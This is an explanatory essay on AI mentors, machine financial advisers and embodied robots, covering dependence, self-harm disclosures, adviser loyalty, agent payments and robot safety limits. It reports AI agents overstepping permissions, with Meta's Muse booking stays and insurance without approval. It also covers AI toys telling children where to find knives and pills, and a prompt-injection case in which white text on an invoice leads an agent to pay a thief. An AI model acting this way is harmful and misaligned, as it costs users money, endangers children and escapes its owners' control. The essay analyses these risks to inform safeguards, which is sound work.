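Attachment to a machine could develop much as a friendship does. Someone mentions a small worry, gets a kind reply and confides something more personal the next day. If the mentor remembers to ask how Tuesday's exam went, it seems to care, and the person doesn't have to explain the background again. A consistent voice makes every session feel like meeting the same individual. After a few months, starting again with a human adviser would take much more effort than opening the app or walking up to the robot.

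Trials support only part of this account. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial in which 981 people exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI randomly assigned participants to text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open conversation. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

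In the revised analysis, neither the voice nor the type of conversation had a significant effect on these outcomes. People who used the chatbot more did worse, whichever group they were in. Heavy use may have made them lonelier, but lonely people may also have used it more. The trial can't separate these explanations because participants decided how long to talk, and there was no group without a chatbot.

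Memory has had a similarly weak effect so far. In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) had 992 people talk to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot remembered earlier conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire, and a third's had no information about the person. People felt closer to the chatbot with each session, and closeness grew about as fast without memory as with it. The number of personal details in people's messages rose faster with memory, although they did not report confiding more.

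After five days, people whose chatbot remembered their conversations or had no personal information were also less comfortable asking acquaintances, friends and experts for advice than at the start. The questionnaire group did not become less comfortable, but the difference between that group and the one without personal information was statistically clear only for experts. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a file seems more like a machine, and so is less likely to replace a friend. This is a guess, and five days is too short to show whether anyone lost contact with human advisers.

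A chatbot's behavior may matter more than its memory. Akbulut and colleagues cite a longer trial by Kirk and colleagues (2025), in which a chatbot that sought a relationship affected people's attachment to it. Giving the chatbot access to earlier chats did not affect people's social or emotional health, but made them more likely to see the AI as a friend than as a tool. A robot mentor can, for example, remember a pupil's plan to apply to college without telling her that it missed her over the weekend.

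A mentor can also direct people back to others. *When AI Gives Advice* recommends that advice on well-being include contact with other people where appropriate. With the pupil who wants to drop chemistry, the robot could end by asking which teacher she will speak to and when, then ask at the next session how the conversation went. Staff could judge the robot partly by whether she kept these appointments and whether she had begun to form her own view before asking for its view.

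Dependence is also a practical problem when a company fails. In December 2024 Embodied, the American maker of Moxie, a $799 companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would stop working because they relied on its servers. Parents had to explain the loss to children who had treated Moxie as a friend. A school that introduces a robot mentor needs a plan for ending the relationship gradually, and a human who already knows the pupils.

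### Robot coaches and talking toys

A 2024 trial by Kian and colleagues, an early test of an embodied coach, compared therapy exercises delivered by a robot with paper worksheets. It found one advantage for the robot, which was that students' anxiety fell significantly right after more of their sessions than with worksheets. Someone who wants to calm down before an exam might value that, but distress also fell over the whole trial among students using worksheets, which could not make them dependent.

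Students grew more open with the robot during the group's 2025 trial. This openness could help a coach understand a problem, but it could also deepen attachment. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether students came to depend on the robot or used what they had learned without it.

A robot coach's form can also affect how people view it. In *Robotic Mental Well-being Coaches for the Workplace* (Spitale, Axelsson and Gunes, 2023), 26 employees did weekly exercises with one of two robots for four weeks. They viewed Misty, a small toy-like robot, more favourably than QTrobot, which looks more like a child. Both robots followed scripts, so the study offers little evidence about open conversation, where the greatest risks lie.

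*Trouble in Toyland 2025*, a report by the consumer group US PIRG Education Fund, describes tests that showed what can go wrong when AI toys have open conversations with children. Kumma, a teddy bear made by FoloToy that ran on GPT-4o, told the testers where to find knives, pills and matches, and explained how to light a match. In longer conversations, it also discussed sexual fetishes in detail. Some toys acted dismayed when the user said it was time to leave, which is the opposite of what a mentor should do.

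FoloToy withdrew its AI toys and announced a safety review, and OpenAI suspended the company's access to its models. FoloToy put the toys back on sale within weeks, saying it had tested and strengthened their safeguards. The review took about a week, which is very little time to test conversations that may last an hour and recur for months.

GPT-4o also powered the advice trial in which fewer than one message in a thousand was potentially harmful. The setting probably explains the difference. Luettgau and colleagues studied adults in 20-minute conversations on chosen subjects and checked every message, while the toy testers deliberately asked about dangerous things and kept talking. A school therefore can't rely on a model's good record with adults. Its robot coach needs testing in long conversations that use a child's vocabulary and cover the subjects pupils are most likely to raise in distress.

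### When a pupil tells a robot about self-harm

Many young people already turn to AI when they want to be listened to. The Pew Research Center found that 12 per cent of US teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or guidance, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly a third of respondents reported talking to an AI instead of a person for "serious conversations".

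The families interviewed by Wen and colleagues imagined an AI family therapist that could help with cyberbullying and other subjects teenagers might find hard to raise. Children often hide such problems because they fear their parents' judgement or punishments such as losing a phone. The teenagers were generally more open to these agents than their parents, who worried more about privacy. Both generations still wanted parents and children to talk directly. An agent that kept every secret would make this hard, but teenagers would probably not confide in it if they expected it to tell their parents everything.

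Suppose a fourteen-year-old is using her school's robot coach to practise for an interview. She says she has been cutting herself and asks it not to tell anyone.

| Choice | What it protects | What it risks |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the confidence | Her privacy and her willingness to talk again | Nobody who can help finds out, even if she is in immediate danger |
| Tell a parent | Care at home and the parent's ability to act | Punishment or worse, if the parent is part of the problem |
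| Call a trained member of staff | Quick help from someone who can assess the danger | Her sense of control, and her trust in the robot |

In a school, calling staff is the best first step. A trained adult can see whether the student needs medical help, ask what has been happening and decide how to involve her parents. If the danger comes from home, that adult can contact child protection services before the parents. Keeping the secret would protect her privacy, but no other person would know about it. A model trained on approval is particularly likely to make this mistake because she asked for secrecy.

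Before the first session, the robot should explain, in words a child understands, that it will tell a named adult if it thinks someone may be in danger. Human staff work under similar rules. In England, government guidance tells school staff never to promise a child secrecy about abuse, and every school must have a senior staff member who leads on protecting children.

When she tells the robot, it should thank her and say who is coming. It should ask plainly whether she is hurt now and whether she is thinking about suicide. A 2014 research review by Dazzi and colleagues found no significant increase in suicidal thoughts among people who were asked about suicide, though adults often fear that the question will plant the idea. The question also helps with misunderstandings. If the robot misheard a remark about cutting paper, a short visit from a teacher does little harm.

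The robot should call someone no matter how she answers. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence advises health professionals not to use risk scales to predict suicide or further self-harm, because the scales predict them poorly. A robot that alerted staff only when its own risk score passed a threshold would make the same mistake, with less information and no clinical training.

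The robot can also offer only conversation on the spot. It cannot treat a wound, take away a blade or walk with her to the nurse, and it has no authority to keep her in the room. It can't judge from a parent's voice on the phone whether she will be safe at home that evening. Somebody has to do these things and check on her the next day. An alert to a shared inbox may go unread because everyone assumes a colleague has dealt with it.

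The school should therefore name one trained person, and a deputy, for every hour that the robot is in use. The alert should go to that person's phone and require an answer. If no answer comes within two minutes, the system should call the deputy and then the school office, while the robot keeps talking to the pupil. If neither person is on duty, the school should switch the robot off. At Altus, the adult in the room would shorten the delay, but would need to know what to do and would have to write down the disclosure, because the robot keeps no record.

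A robot mentor at home has no staff to call, but it can give the number of a crisis line or the emergency services. California already requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. A teenager in distress would still have to make the call, however. Before the first conversation, the family and the teenager could agree on an adult whom the robot will contact, such as an aunt or a family doctor, in case the teenager cannot safely confide in a parent.

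Some teenagers will confide less in a robot that calls for help. A school can reduce this problem by giving the pupil as much control as is safe. She could choose which of two trained adults comes, help decide what her parents hear, and be present when they hear it. The teenagers in Wen and colleagues' study wanted a say in what their parents learn, and this would give them one without letting a frightened fourteen-year-old decide alone that nobody should know.

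## Can a machine financial consultant give suitable and loyal advice?

Someone who puts her savings into the wrong fund may not find out until she retires, much longer than the year or two it usually takes a pupil to find out that she dropped the wrong subject. Human financial advisers have to meet standards of suitability and loyalty. Suitable advice fits the client's aims, means, knowledge and tolerance for loss. Loyalty requires the adviser to put the client's interest before his own or his employer's.

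Advice can be suitable without being loyal, and the reverse. A salesman who recommends a broad share fund to a thirty-year-old with a steady job, but picks the version that pays his firm the most, is disloyal even though his advice is broadly suitable. A devoted nephew who puts his aunt's whole pension into one promising company is loyal, but his advice is unsuitable. Almost all the evidence on how machines perform on either standard comes from advice given as text on a screen.

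### The facts an adviser needs first

Before recommending an investment, a British adviser has to learn what the client wants the money for and when, what she earns, owes and owns, how large a loss she could bear, and how much she understands about investing. If she won't supply these facts, the adviser must not make a recommendation.

A client's circumstances can change which advice is suitable. Suppose two people each ask where to invest £10,000. One owes £8,000 on a credit card at 22 per cent, so paying it off would save her about £1,760 a year in interest without any risk. The other needs the money for a house deposit in eighteen months, when share prices might be well down. A share fund would suit neither of them, but their question alone doesn't give a chatbot enough information to rule one out.

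People often leave such details out. For *AI Financial Advice* (2026), Choukhmane, de Silva and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a language model that had no prior information about them. The average description was 43 words, and only 34 per cent of people mentioned a sum of money.

In *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could ask the questions a good adviser would ask. They recruited 64 people through a university and kept the data of 60. Each participant played an investor described in a short story that implied three preferences, such as steady dividends, without listing them. The model, Llama 3.1 8B, asked questions until it had enough information, which typically took about five minutes. For comparison, a human financial expert interviewed a few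 of the participants.

The expert identified 85 per cent of the preferences and the model about 70 per cent. Guessing would have scored 50 per cent. The model came close to the expert with a growth investor and a cautious income investor, but it scored 53 per cent against the expert's 89 with a risk-taker who wanted undervalued companies.

Some participants confused terms such as "growth" and "value" shares. The model also recorded preferences that nobody had expressed, particularly after contradictory answers. For instance, an investor might like companies that sell non-essential goods but ask for shares that don't rise and fall with the economy, even though people buy fewer of those goods in a recession. A competent adviser would point out the contradiction and ask again. Newer models would probably do better than Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The expert's score comes from only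 nine interviews.

### Advice measured against economic theory

Choukhmane and colleagues also simulated 1,000 people who followed a model's advice all their lives from the age of 22. Each year, each person asked GPT-5.2 a question that a similar survey respondent had written, updated with the simulated person's own income and savings. The model answered in up to 200 words, and a second model turned the answer into amounts to spend, save and invest. The simulation then added random pay changes, job losses and market returns.

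The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, a standard economic account of how people should spread their spending over a lifetime. It recommends saving in good years for lean ones, keeping a reserve, and owning a broad range of shares, but fewer later in life. By this measure, the advice would improve on what most people do. A third of the respondents owned no shares, and more than a fifth of every age group had less than $10,000. Almost all the simulated people owned shares, and virtually all had more than $10,000 by the age of 30. Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra gave similar advice.

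The advice was weaker when circumstances changed. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by about half, and the model had them cut spending about as sharply even if they had savings to soften the fall. Over 98 per cent of the yearly withdrawals it recommended to retired people were 4 per cent of their savings or less. The 4 per cent limit is a common rule of thumb, but it made them spend too little by the theory's standard. A couple who want to leave money to their children might prefer that rule, but an adviser would have to ask them to find out.

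Some of these faults came from how the questions were written. When the researchers supplied complete figures and told the model to act as a professional adviser, it handled job losses better and relied less on rules of thumb. People who know least about money are unlikely to write such a question. In the simulation, questions from respondents who missed at least one of five financial literacy questions led to $46,000, or about 4 per cent, less wealth at age 60.

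Clients with the same circumstances should also get similar advice. When the researchers sent the same question five times, the recommended share of savings in equities typically varied by 6.5 percentage points (the median standard deviation) and yearly spending by $3,220. Adding "I am a woman" instead of "I am a man" to the same question lowered the recommended share in diversified equity funds by about half a percentage point that year. Women's own questions also differed from men's, for instance by mentioning stocks less often, and these differences had a larger effect. An adviser has good reason to respond to what clients ask for, but not to recommend less risk because of their sex alone.

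There is less evidence comparing machines with human planners. Choukhmane and colleagues cite Rumpf and colleagues (2026), who found that language models responded far more to a client's attitude to risk than professional advisers did, but gave inconsistent answers. TechRadar's *The AI advice gap*, an opinion article by the founder of a brokerage group, describes a test on five real cases in which chatbots did worse than certified planners because the chatbots missed emotional and practical circumstances. The article doesn't name the study, so this result deserves little weight.

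### Can clients tell a good adviser from a bad one?

In the second half of their experiment, Takayanagi and colleagues had each participant discuss four shares with the model and then rank them for the investor they were playing. A financial expert had already scored the same shares. To compare the two rankings, the researchers used Spearman's rank correlation, which for four shares without ties is:

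*ρ* = 1 − (sum of *d*²) ÷ 10

Here *d* is the difference between a share's positions in the two rankings. Identical rankings score 1, and exactly reversed rankings score −1. A participant who swaps the best and worst shares scores −0.8.

| Version of the adviser | All participants | Model understood the client | Model misunderstood the client |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information about the client | 0.11 | – | – |
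| Personalised | 0.31 | 0.48 | −0.23 |
| Personalised and extroverted | 0.12 | 0.24 | −0.29 |
| Personalised and conscientious | 0.26 | 0.37 | −0.03 |

Personalised advice helped when the model's profile of the client was accurate, but tended to point people towards the wrong shares when it wasn't. Participants didn't notice the difference. They rated how well the adviser understood their needs on a seven-point scale, giving 5.76 to the version with no information about them and 5.72 to the personalised one.

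The two personalities in the table came from written instructions. The extroverted adviser used more positive language and tended to overlook serious drawbacks, while the conscientious one expressed more doubt. People ranked the shares less well with the extroverted adviser but were more willing to use it (5.46 against 4.89). Emotional trust was also higher for the extroverted adviser among participants whom both versions had understood (5.24 against 4.71), but the difference across all participants was not statistically significant.

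The experiment is better evidence about what people like than about which personality gives better advice. Participants ranked only four shares, so scores vary widely from person to person, and a gap of 0.14 among 31 people could easily be due to chance. They were also playing a role and had none of their own savings at stake. Still, customer ratings would probably favour the cheerful adviser, as they favour a flattering mentor.

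A chat format could increase trust in automated financial advice even before current language models. In *Conversational robo advisors as surrogates of trust* (2021), Hildebrand and Bergner studied robo-advisers, automated services that choose investments based on a client's answers to set questions. People trusted these services more when the questions came in a conversation, and were more willing to accept the recommendation. They also thought the firm was more benevolent, although the chat format is not evidence of its motives.

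### How an adviser can steer without lying

A reviewer can check suitability by comparing the advice with the client's circumstances. Disloyalty is harder to detect because everything the adviser says may be true.

Suppose a client wants to invest £50,000 for 20 years. Two funds hold similar shares and grow by 5 per cent a year before fees. One charges 0.2 per cent a year, while the other charges 1.2 per cent and pays a commission to the company that runs the AI adviser. If the model's instructions favour the expensive fund, it can rank that fund first without being given a reason. It can describe that fund as "managed by experienced professionals" and the other as one that "only follows the market", or leave the cheaper fund out altogether.

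| Yearly fee | Growth after the fee | Value after 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4.8% | £127,700 |
| 1.2% | 3.8% | £105,400 |

The final value is £50,000 × (1.05 − fee)²⁰, so fluent advice that steers the client towards the second fund costs her about £22,300. She may never notice, because the extra fee is only about £500 in the first year, the fund deducts it before reporting her returns, and her money still more than doubles.

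Human advisers also have conflicts of interest. Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar (2012) sent people posing as clients to American advisers, who often pushed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a low-fee, well-diversified portfolio. Britain banned commission on new retail investment advice from the end of 2012. A language model earns no commission, but its owner can, and one hidden instruction can bias the model's advice to every client at once. Bias can also come from a product list limited to the owner's partners, or from web pages that sellers write to influence models' recommendations.

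Users are bad at spotting advertising inside a chatbot's answers. In *GenAI Advertising* (2024), Tang, Sun and colleagues gave 179 people a chatbot with no adverts, labelled adverts or unlabelled adverts woven into its replies. Participants struggled to detect the adverts and rated replies with unlabelled adverts more highly. They found the adverts manipulative once they knew about them. The study used everyday tasks, so it doesn't show how much money people would lose if a chatbot recommended a sponsored fund.

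A model can favour products without anyone paying for it. Fewer than 3 per cent of Choukhmane's respondents named a specific investment product, yet the model mentioned Vanguard's products in 7 per cent of its answers. Vanguard is known for low fees, so this may well have helped clients. But it shows that being mentioned in the model's answers could be worth a lot to a fund company.

An AI adviser's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single client can't tell whether a recommendation was influenced by a commission or came up by chance. An auditor could give the adviser the same few hundred cases with and without the commission arrangement, then compare how often it ranked each fund first and how much the recommended funds cost. If the owner's fund ranks higher only when it pays a commission, the adviser is disloyal, even if everything it says is accurate.

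### Informing, recommending and acting

A machine financial consultant can inform a client, recommend a product or act for her. If it only explains what a fund fee is, she has to work out what suits her. If it tells her to buy a particular fund, she still has to decide whether to buy it. If it buys the fund with her money without her approval, a mistake can cost money before any human has seen it.

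A conversation can move from giving information to making a recommendation. If a client tells a model their age and income and it then names one fund, it has in practice made a recommendation, even if it adds that this is "not financial advice". The UK's Financial Conduct Authority judges such answers by their content, according to TechRadar, and its Mills Review has examined how AI affects the legal boundary between information and advice.

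An agent with access to accounts can easily go from recommending to acting. *How Meta's Muse aids Intuit's push into small business banking* (Adams, 2026) reported in October 2026 that Intuit was adding Meta's agent Muse to its QuickBooks accounting software. The integration gives business owners quick access to financial services and payments within QuickBooks.

### Meta's Muse

Muse is a personal agent that shops, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates for its user. Meta released it in the United States in September 2026 and later in the UK. It works mainly through text, but users can give it a name and an avatar, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta also plans to put it into AI glasses. Muse already handles the kind of permissions and payments that a financial consultant would need, although it is not one itself.

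Meta (2026) describes several layers of protection. Each user's Muse agent runs on its own virtual computer in the cloud, and a separate agent, Sentinel, must approve anything Muse sends to the internet. Muse can use passwords and payment details but can't see them. It records its actions and asks the user before sensitive ones, such as a purchase. GeekRadar's *Meta launches Muse in the UK* (2026) explains that every purchase in the UK needs a separate approval, even when the user has already connected the shop and saved a card. One payment method creates a virtual card that works only for the approved purchase.

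Some Meta staff have reported failures in the company's Muse AI agent, according to a Reuters investigation of more than two dozen internal posts, carried in The Straits Times' *Not a-Muse-d! As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent*. One employee was getting messages about fishing weather when Muse added balances for two bank accounts, although he had never discussed banking with it. Reuters could not establish whether the figures belonged to somebody else or were invented, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's Muse AI Accessed Signal Messages in Tests*. Either failure would be serious in a financial adviser, because the first exposes another client's finances and the second could lead someone to make decisions based on money that doesn't exist.

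Other employees reported losses. One said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. Another said it had accidentally signed him up for dog insurance at $888 a month instead of $200, according to Infobae's *Empleados de Meta alertaron que Muse* (2026). The difference would cost him $8,256 over a year. Meta called the cases Reuters had found "isolated incidents", attributed many of the strange messages to hallucinations it had since fixed, and said employees use different versions than the public does.

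These reports come from staff whose job includes finding faults, and Muse had more than 10 million downloads, so we can't tell from them how often customers lose money. But they show that a promise of approval before every purchase is not enough evidence that users always approve purchases or understand what they are approving.

Muse's loyalty is also hard for outsiders to judge. Meta doesn't share conversations with its advertising systems, and Muse launched without adverts. But purchases could still "indirectly" influence the adverts people see, according to Engadget's *Meta reveals its AI agent that can shop*. Subscriptions of $20 and $100 a month give Meta a reason to please users rather than advertisers, though most people are expected to use the free version.

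An agent can also give an incomplete comparison without favouring anyone. Amazon has blocked Muse from shopping on its site, according to Asianet Newsable's *PayPal Joins Meta’s Muse Checkout Ecosystem*, so the lowest price Muse finds may not be the lowest available. A financial agent that can't see some banks' accounts would have the same problem and should name the banks it left out.

### When the agent can move money

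The simplest danger is that the agent misunderstands an instruction. If a client tells it to "move the spare money into savings", it may transfer the £900 she has set aside for rent, because nothing in her account identifies the money as rent. Speech recognition can also transcribe "fifteen hundred" as "fifty hundred".

Fraudsters can deceive either the agent or its owner. They might build a shop that looks genuine to software, or imitate a client's voice and ask for a transfer. They can also plant instructions in text the agent will read, which is called prompt injection. A language model receives both its owner's request and a web page's contents as text, and it can mistake one for the other. An invoice might contain a line in white lettering saying that the supplier's bank details have changed and that the client has already agreed. A person wouldn't see the line, but the agent could read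 it and pay the thief.

Speed makes all these faults more expensive. An agent that wrongly repeats a £20 purchase every minute would spend £9,600 in an eight-hour night, whereas its human owner would probably have stopped after two purchases.

| Danger | Spending limit | Confirmation | Reversal period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood instruction | Caps the loss | Works if the client reads the details | Lets the client undo it |
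| Planted text | Caps the loss | Works if separate software shows the true payee | Helps if someone notices in time |
| Fraudulent seller | Caps the loss | Weak if the client is deceived too | Helps if the money has not left |
| Runaway repetition | Stops it early | Stops it, unless approval has become a habit | Recovers some of the money |
| Many agents selling at once | Little effect | Slows the selling | Little effect, since prices have moved |

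Spending limits work even if nobody notices a fault, but they have to cover long periods as well as single payments. A thief who stays under a limit of £100 a day can still take £3,000 in a month. A monthly limit of £500 would reduce that loss, and the client could approve larger payments herself.

A request to approve a payment should include the payee, the amount, any recurring charge and whether the client can get the money back. "Approve dog insurance?" would have left out the premium policy's price of $888 a month. People who get too many requests learn to approve them without reading, so an agent should save them for payments that are large, unusual or hard to reverse. The software that displays the request needs to get the details from the bank or shop, because an agent that has misread an invoice will repeat the mistake in its summary.

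Reversing an agent's mistakes works better for shopping than for investing. Muse's payment partner covers lost or damaged goods and guarantees returns on eligible purchases, but these terms help little with a transfer to a swindler. If an agent wrongly sells £20,000 of shares and prices rise by 3 per cent before the client notices, buying them back costs an extra £600. A delay before a large sale or transfer is therefore safer than a right to cancel it afterwards. British banks can already hold some payments for up to three extra days when they suspect fraud.

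These controls do little when many agents act alike. If 200,000 clients each have £10,000 in the same fund and one model advises them all to leave, the fund has to pay out £2 billion. Bank deposits could move even faster. In March 2023, Silicon Valley Bank's customers, making their own decisions, tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day. Agents that constantly search for safer accounts or higher interest could empty a bank overnight.

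Choukhmane's results give some reason for concern, because models from two companies gave similar advice. When people mentioned inflation or a recession, GPT-5.2 recommended holding about 2 percentage points less in shares. On £100 billion of savings, that would mean selling about £2 billion. But the model varied its answers and rarely told clients to rearrange what they already owned, which would reduce the pressure to sell. The simulation didn't include how clients' trades affect prices, so it doesn't show which tendency would matter more in a crisis.

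Agents may also share less obvious habits. Microsoft Research's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) had AI agents buy from other AI agents in a simulated market. The buyers strongly favoured the first offer they received, so sellers gained far more by responding quickly than by offering something better. If financial agents shopped this way, the fastest lender could win customers from a cheaper one.

### What a camera and a voice would add

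Muse's planned move to glasses shows how an embodied adviser could be useful. A person buying a car on credit could look at the loan agreement and hear the total cost before signing. A camera would also save a client from typing in the figures on a pension statement.

These sensors could also help the agent protect a client. Suppose a 79-year-old woman asks to transfer £30,000 to her grandson. She has asked the same question three times, and each time a man off camera tells her what to say. A human adviser would ask to speak to her alone. The agent could delay the payment, ask her in simple words what it is for, and arrange a call with a human when she is alone. American brokers already ask clients to name a trusted contact, and they can temporarily hold a payment if they suspect someone is exploiting an older client.

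The agent can easily misread a client. She may repeat herself because the line is bad, and a relative may be there to help at her request. Software is unreliable at inferring emotions, so the agent should treat these signs as a reason to ask a question or call a colleague. Refusing a competent adult her own money because of her tone of voice would also harm her.

A seller could use the same signals against her. Hesitation may show that a small discount would close the sale, and a tired client may agree to a product just to end the conversation. The relative's voice could show whom the seller has to persuade. The agent might then choose a warmer tone or mention that the offer ends today, without giving her false information.

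A firm could separate protection from selling by using these signals only to slow or stop a transaction. The software that detects confusion would send its warnings to a trained human and never to the software that chooses products. The firm would also need to keep the data out of its marketing records. Because the firm would control both programs, clients would need an outside inspector to confirm that they were separate.

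### Help for people who get no advice

The best argument for machine advisers is that most people don't have a human adviser. An adviser who charges 1 per cent a year earns £500 from a client with £50,000, but only £30 from one with £3,000, which would not pay for an hour's work. Human advisers therefore have little reason to take on people with small savings or debts. A language model can answer their questions at almost no extra cost.

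Choukhmane and colleagues cite surveys in which around half of adults in the United States and Britain had used AI for financial guidance, and 48 per cent of their own respondents had done so in the previous three months. The advice they simulated would help many of these people build a reserve and avoid risky bets on single companies, but the researchers did not measure whether anyone would follow it. Most people in the UK government's trial reported following a model's personal advice, but that advice did not cover money.

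Imperfect advice from a machine may be an improvement for someone who would otherwise ask a friend or a stranger on social media. Someone who would give up a good human adviser has more to lose, particularly since users of general chatbots in Britain cannot turn to the Financial Ombudsman Service if the advice goes wrong, as TechRadar notes.

The help is safest when the client can check it and it depends little on judging her character or predicting markets. A model can rank debts by interest rate, work out how many months of rent a savings account would cover, explain a letter from a pension provider, or calculate what a fee will cost in pounds over 20 years. A client who asked for the fee calculation before choosing between the two funds would see the £22,300 that a disloyal adviser had left out.

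## Can the body be kept from injuring people?

An agent that gives bad financial advice can ruin a client. If it has a physical body, it can also injure people, and the risk of injury depends mainly on the body's form.

| Form | Main physical hazards | Main protection |
|---|---|---|
| Avatar on a screen | Almost none | None needed |
| Smart glasses | Distraction while walking or driving | Fewer messages when the wearer is moving |
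| Seated or fixed robot | Pinched fingers, hot motors, a blow from an arm | Covered joints, weak motors, force limits |
| Walking robot | Collisions and falls, plus all the hazards of a seated robot | Low mass, low speed, clear space |

The school robots of 2026 barely move. Ameca gestures and changes its expression but can't walk, and Sally, the robot planned for a New York district, sits. A pupil could still trap a finger in a joint, but these robots are more likely to do harm by giving wrong answers or leaking conversations.

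That would change if robots walked between the desks, as Honor has proposed. Scientific American's *Meet Your Future Robot Servants, Caregivers and Explorers* describes a dishwashing robot at Stanford that worked normally until an unusually large group came to watch. The robot could no longer detect where to put the dishes with so many people around it, and a classroom is that crowded every day.

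### How fast can an arm safely move?

Engineers start by making the body less dangerous. A light arm carries less energy, a weak motor can't press hard, and a soft cover cushions a blow. Engineers also limit the arm's speed.

The best-known limits come from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 document from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on industrial robots that share a workspace with people. ISO has since moved its contents into the 2025 edition of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots. The highest safe speed at contact is:

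*v* = *F* ÷ √(*μk*)

Here *F* is the permitted force, *k* is the stiffness of the body part, and *μ* combines the masses of the person and the robot:

1 ÷ *μ* = 1 ÷ *m*(person) + 1 ÷ *m*(robot)

The formula treats the body part as a spring. At contact, the moving masses have energy ½*μv*², and a spring squeezed with a force *F* stores *F*² ÷ 2*k*. Setting the two equal gives the speed at which the force just reaches its limit.

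Suppose a robot hands out books with an arm whose moving parts weigh 6 kg. The standard's formula for the robot's mass is half the weight of the moving parts plus the load, which gives 4 kg with a 1 kg book. The other figures in the table come from the standard.

| Body part | Permitted force | Stiffness | Mass of body part | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand | 280 N | 75 N/mm | 0.6 kg | 1.4 m/s |
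| Chest | 280 N | 25 N/mm | 40 kg | 0.93 m/s |
| Face | 65 N | 75 N/mm | 4.4 kg | 0.16 m/s |

The 280-newton limits apply to a brief blow and are twice those for a steady push. The standard has no limit for a blow to the face, because a robot should never hit anyone there, so the last row uses the steady-push limit as an illustration. Separate limits on pressure cover small or sharp objects, because a pencil in the robot's grip, for example, concentrates the force on one point.

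None of these limits covers children. ISO wrote them for workers, and the pressure limits come from tests of the pressure at which 100 adult volunteers began to feel pain. Putting a child's weight into the formula raises the permitted speed. If the mass behind the chest is 15 kg instead of 40 kg, the limit rises to 1.0 m/s, because a lighter body is easier to push away. A safe limit for children would need force and stiffness values for children, which the standard doesn't include.

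A child's face may also be at the height of an adult's chest. Until better figures exist, a school could apply the limit for the face wherever the robot's arm can reach a child. At 0.16 m/s, it would take about three seconds to move a book half a metre, which is slow but acceptable in a lesson.

### A controller that the model can't overrule

A language model should not be responsible for keeping to these limits. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind told models a robot's physical limits, such as a maximum lift of 20 kg, and asked them to point to the objects in a picture that the robot could handle. The models broke the stated limits in 38.6 to 75 per cent of cases. Further training on only 200 examples gave one model a lower violation rate than all the others, but newer models still need a separate safeguard.

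The usual safeguard is a small safety controller between the model and the motors, with its own sensors. If the model commands a speed of 1.5 m/s and the limit is 0.9 m/s, the controller reduces the speed. It stops the motors if the arm meets unexpected resistance. The controller doesn't process language, so spoken or written instructions can't persuade it to make an exception. *Inspect Robots* (2026), a set of tools for testing robots driven by language models, includes a simple guard of this kind, which cuts any command back to the arm's operating limits. An emergency stop button also lets people nearby halt the machine.

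The controller is easier to trust if it is simple. Rueß (2022), in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*, points out that established safety engineering works only for systems that behave predictably in well-defined settings. A controller with a few fixed rules can be such a system, unlike a language model. For many safety functions on industrial robots, engineers have to show that a dangerous failure will happen less than once in a million hours of operation, and nobody can show anything close to that for a language model.

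Speed is another reason to keep the two apart. Jindal and colleagues also showed models short videos of accidents and asked for the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers were off by about 0.75 seconds on average. In that time, an arm moving at 0.93 m/s travels 70 cm. According to *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), no benchmark yet times a real robot's whole response to a danger.

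A model that watches for people can still be a useful second layer. Google claims in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that its own model halts a humanoid when a person is nearby and lets it resume only once the area is clear. If the model fails to recognise a small child crouching behind a desk, the controller still has to limit the force of the collision. The controller also needs protection from intruders like those who could take over Unitree's robots.

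### When the robot can fall

A walking robot can hit a person with its whole weight. For a 60 kg humanoid hitting an adult's chest, the formula limits the speed to about 0.36 m/s, roughly a quarter of walking pace. This limit is only a rough guide because ISO designed the formula for robot arms.

A fall is much worse. If the robot's centre of mass is 0.9 m above the floor, its potential energy is:

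*E* = *mgh* = 60 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 530 joules

A fall releases nearly all of this energy, while the blow to the chest in the table involves only 1.6 joules. The floor would absorb much of the energy, but if just 5 per cent went into a child underneath, that would still be about 17 times the energy of the chest blow that the standard permits for an adult.

An emergency stop can also cause an accident. A robot that balances on two legs needs power to stay upright, so cutting the power can make it fall, whereas a seated robot would stay in place. A two-legged robot therefore needs a controlled stop, in which it kneels or lowers itself before the motors switch off. This takes time and depends on the balance software, which may be the part that has failed.

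The remaining protection is to keep people at a distance. A robot 1.8 m tall can fall on anyone within about 1.8 m of its feet, so it needs a clear circle of roughly ten square metres that moves with it. Few classrooms have that much space. A wide, heavy base on wheels avoids most of the problem, and probably no lesson requires a tutor with legs.

### Gentle movements that cause harm

A robot that slowly hands a three-year-old his grandmother's pills stays within every limit on speed and force. The safety controller can't prevent this because it has no information about what the pills are or who is taking them. Researchers call preventing this kind of harm semantic safety, because the danger comes from what an action means in its setting.

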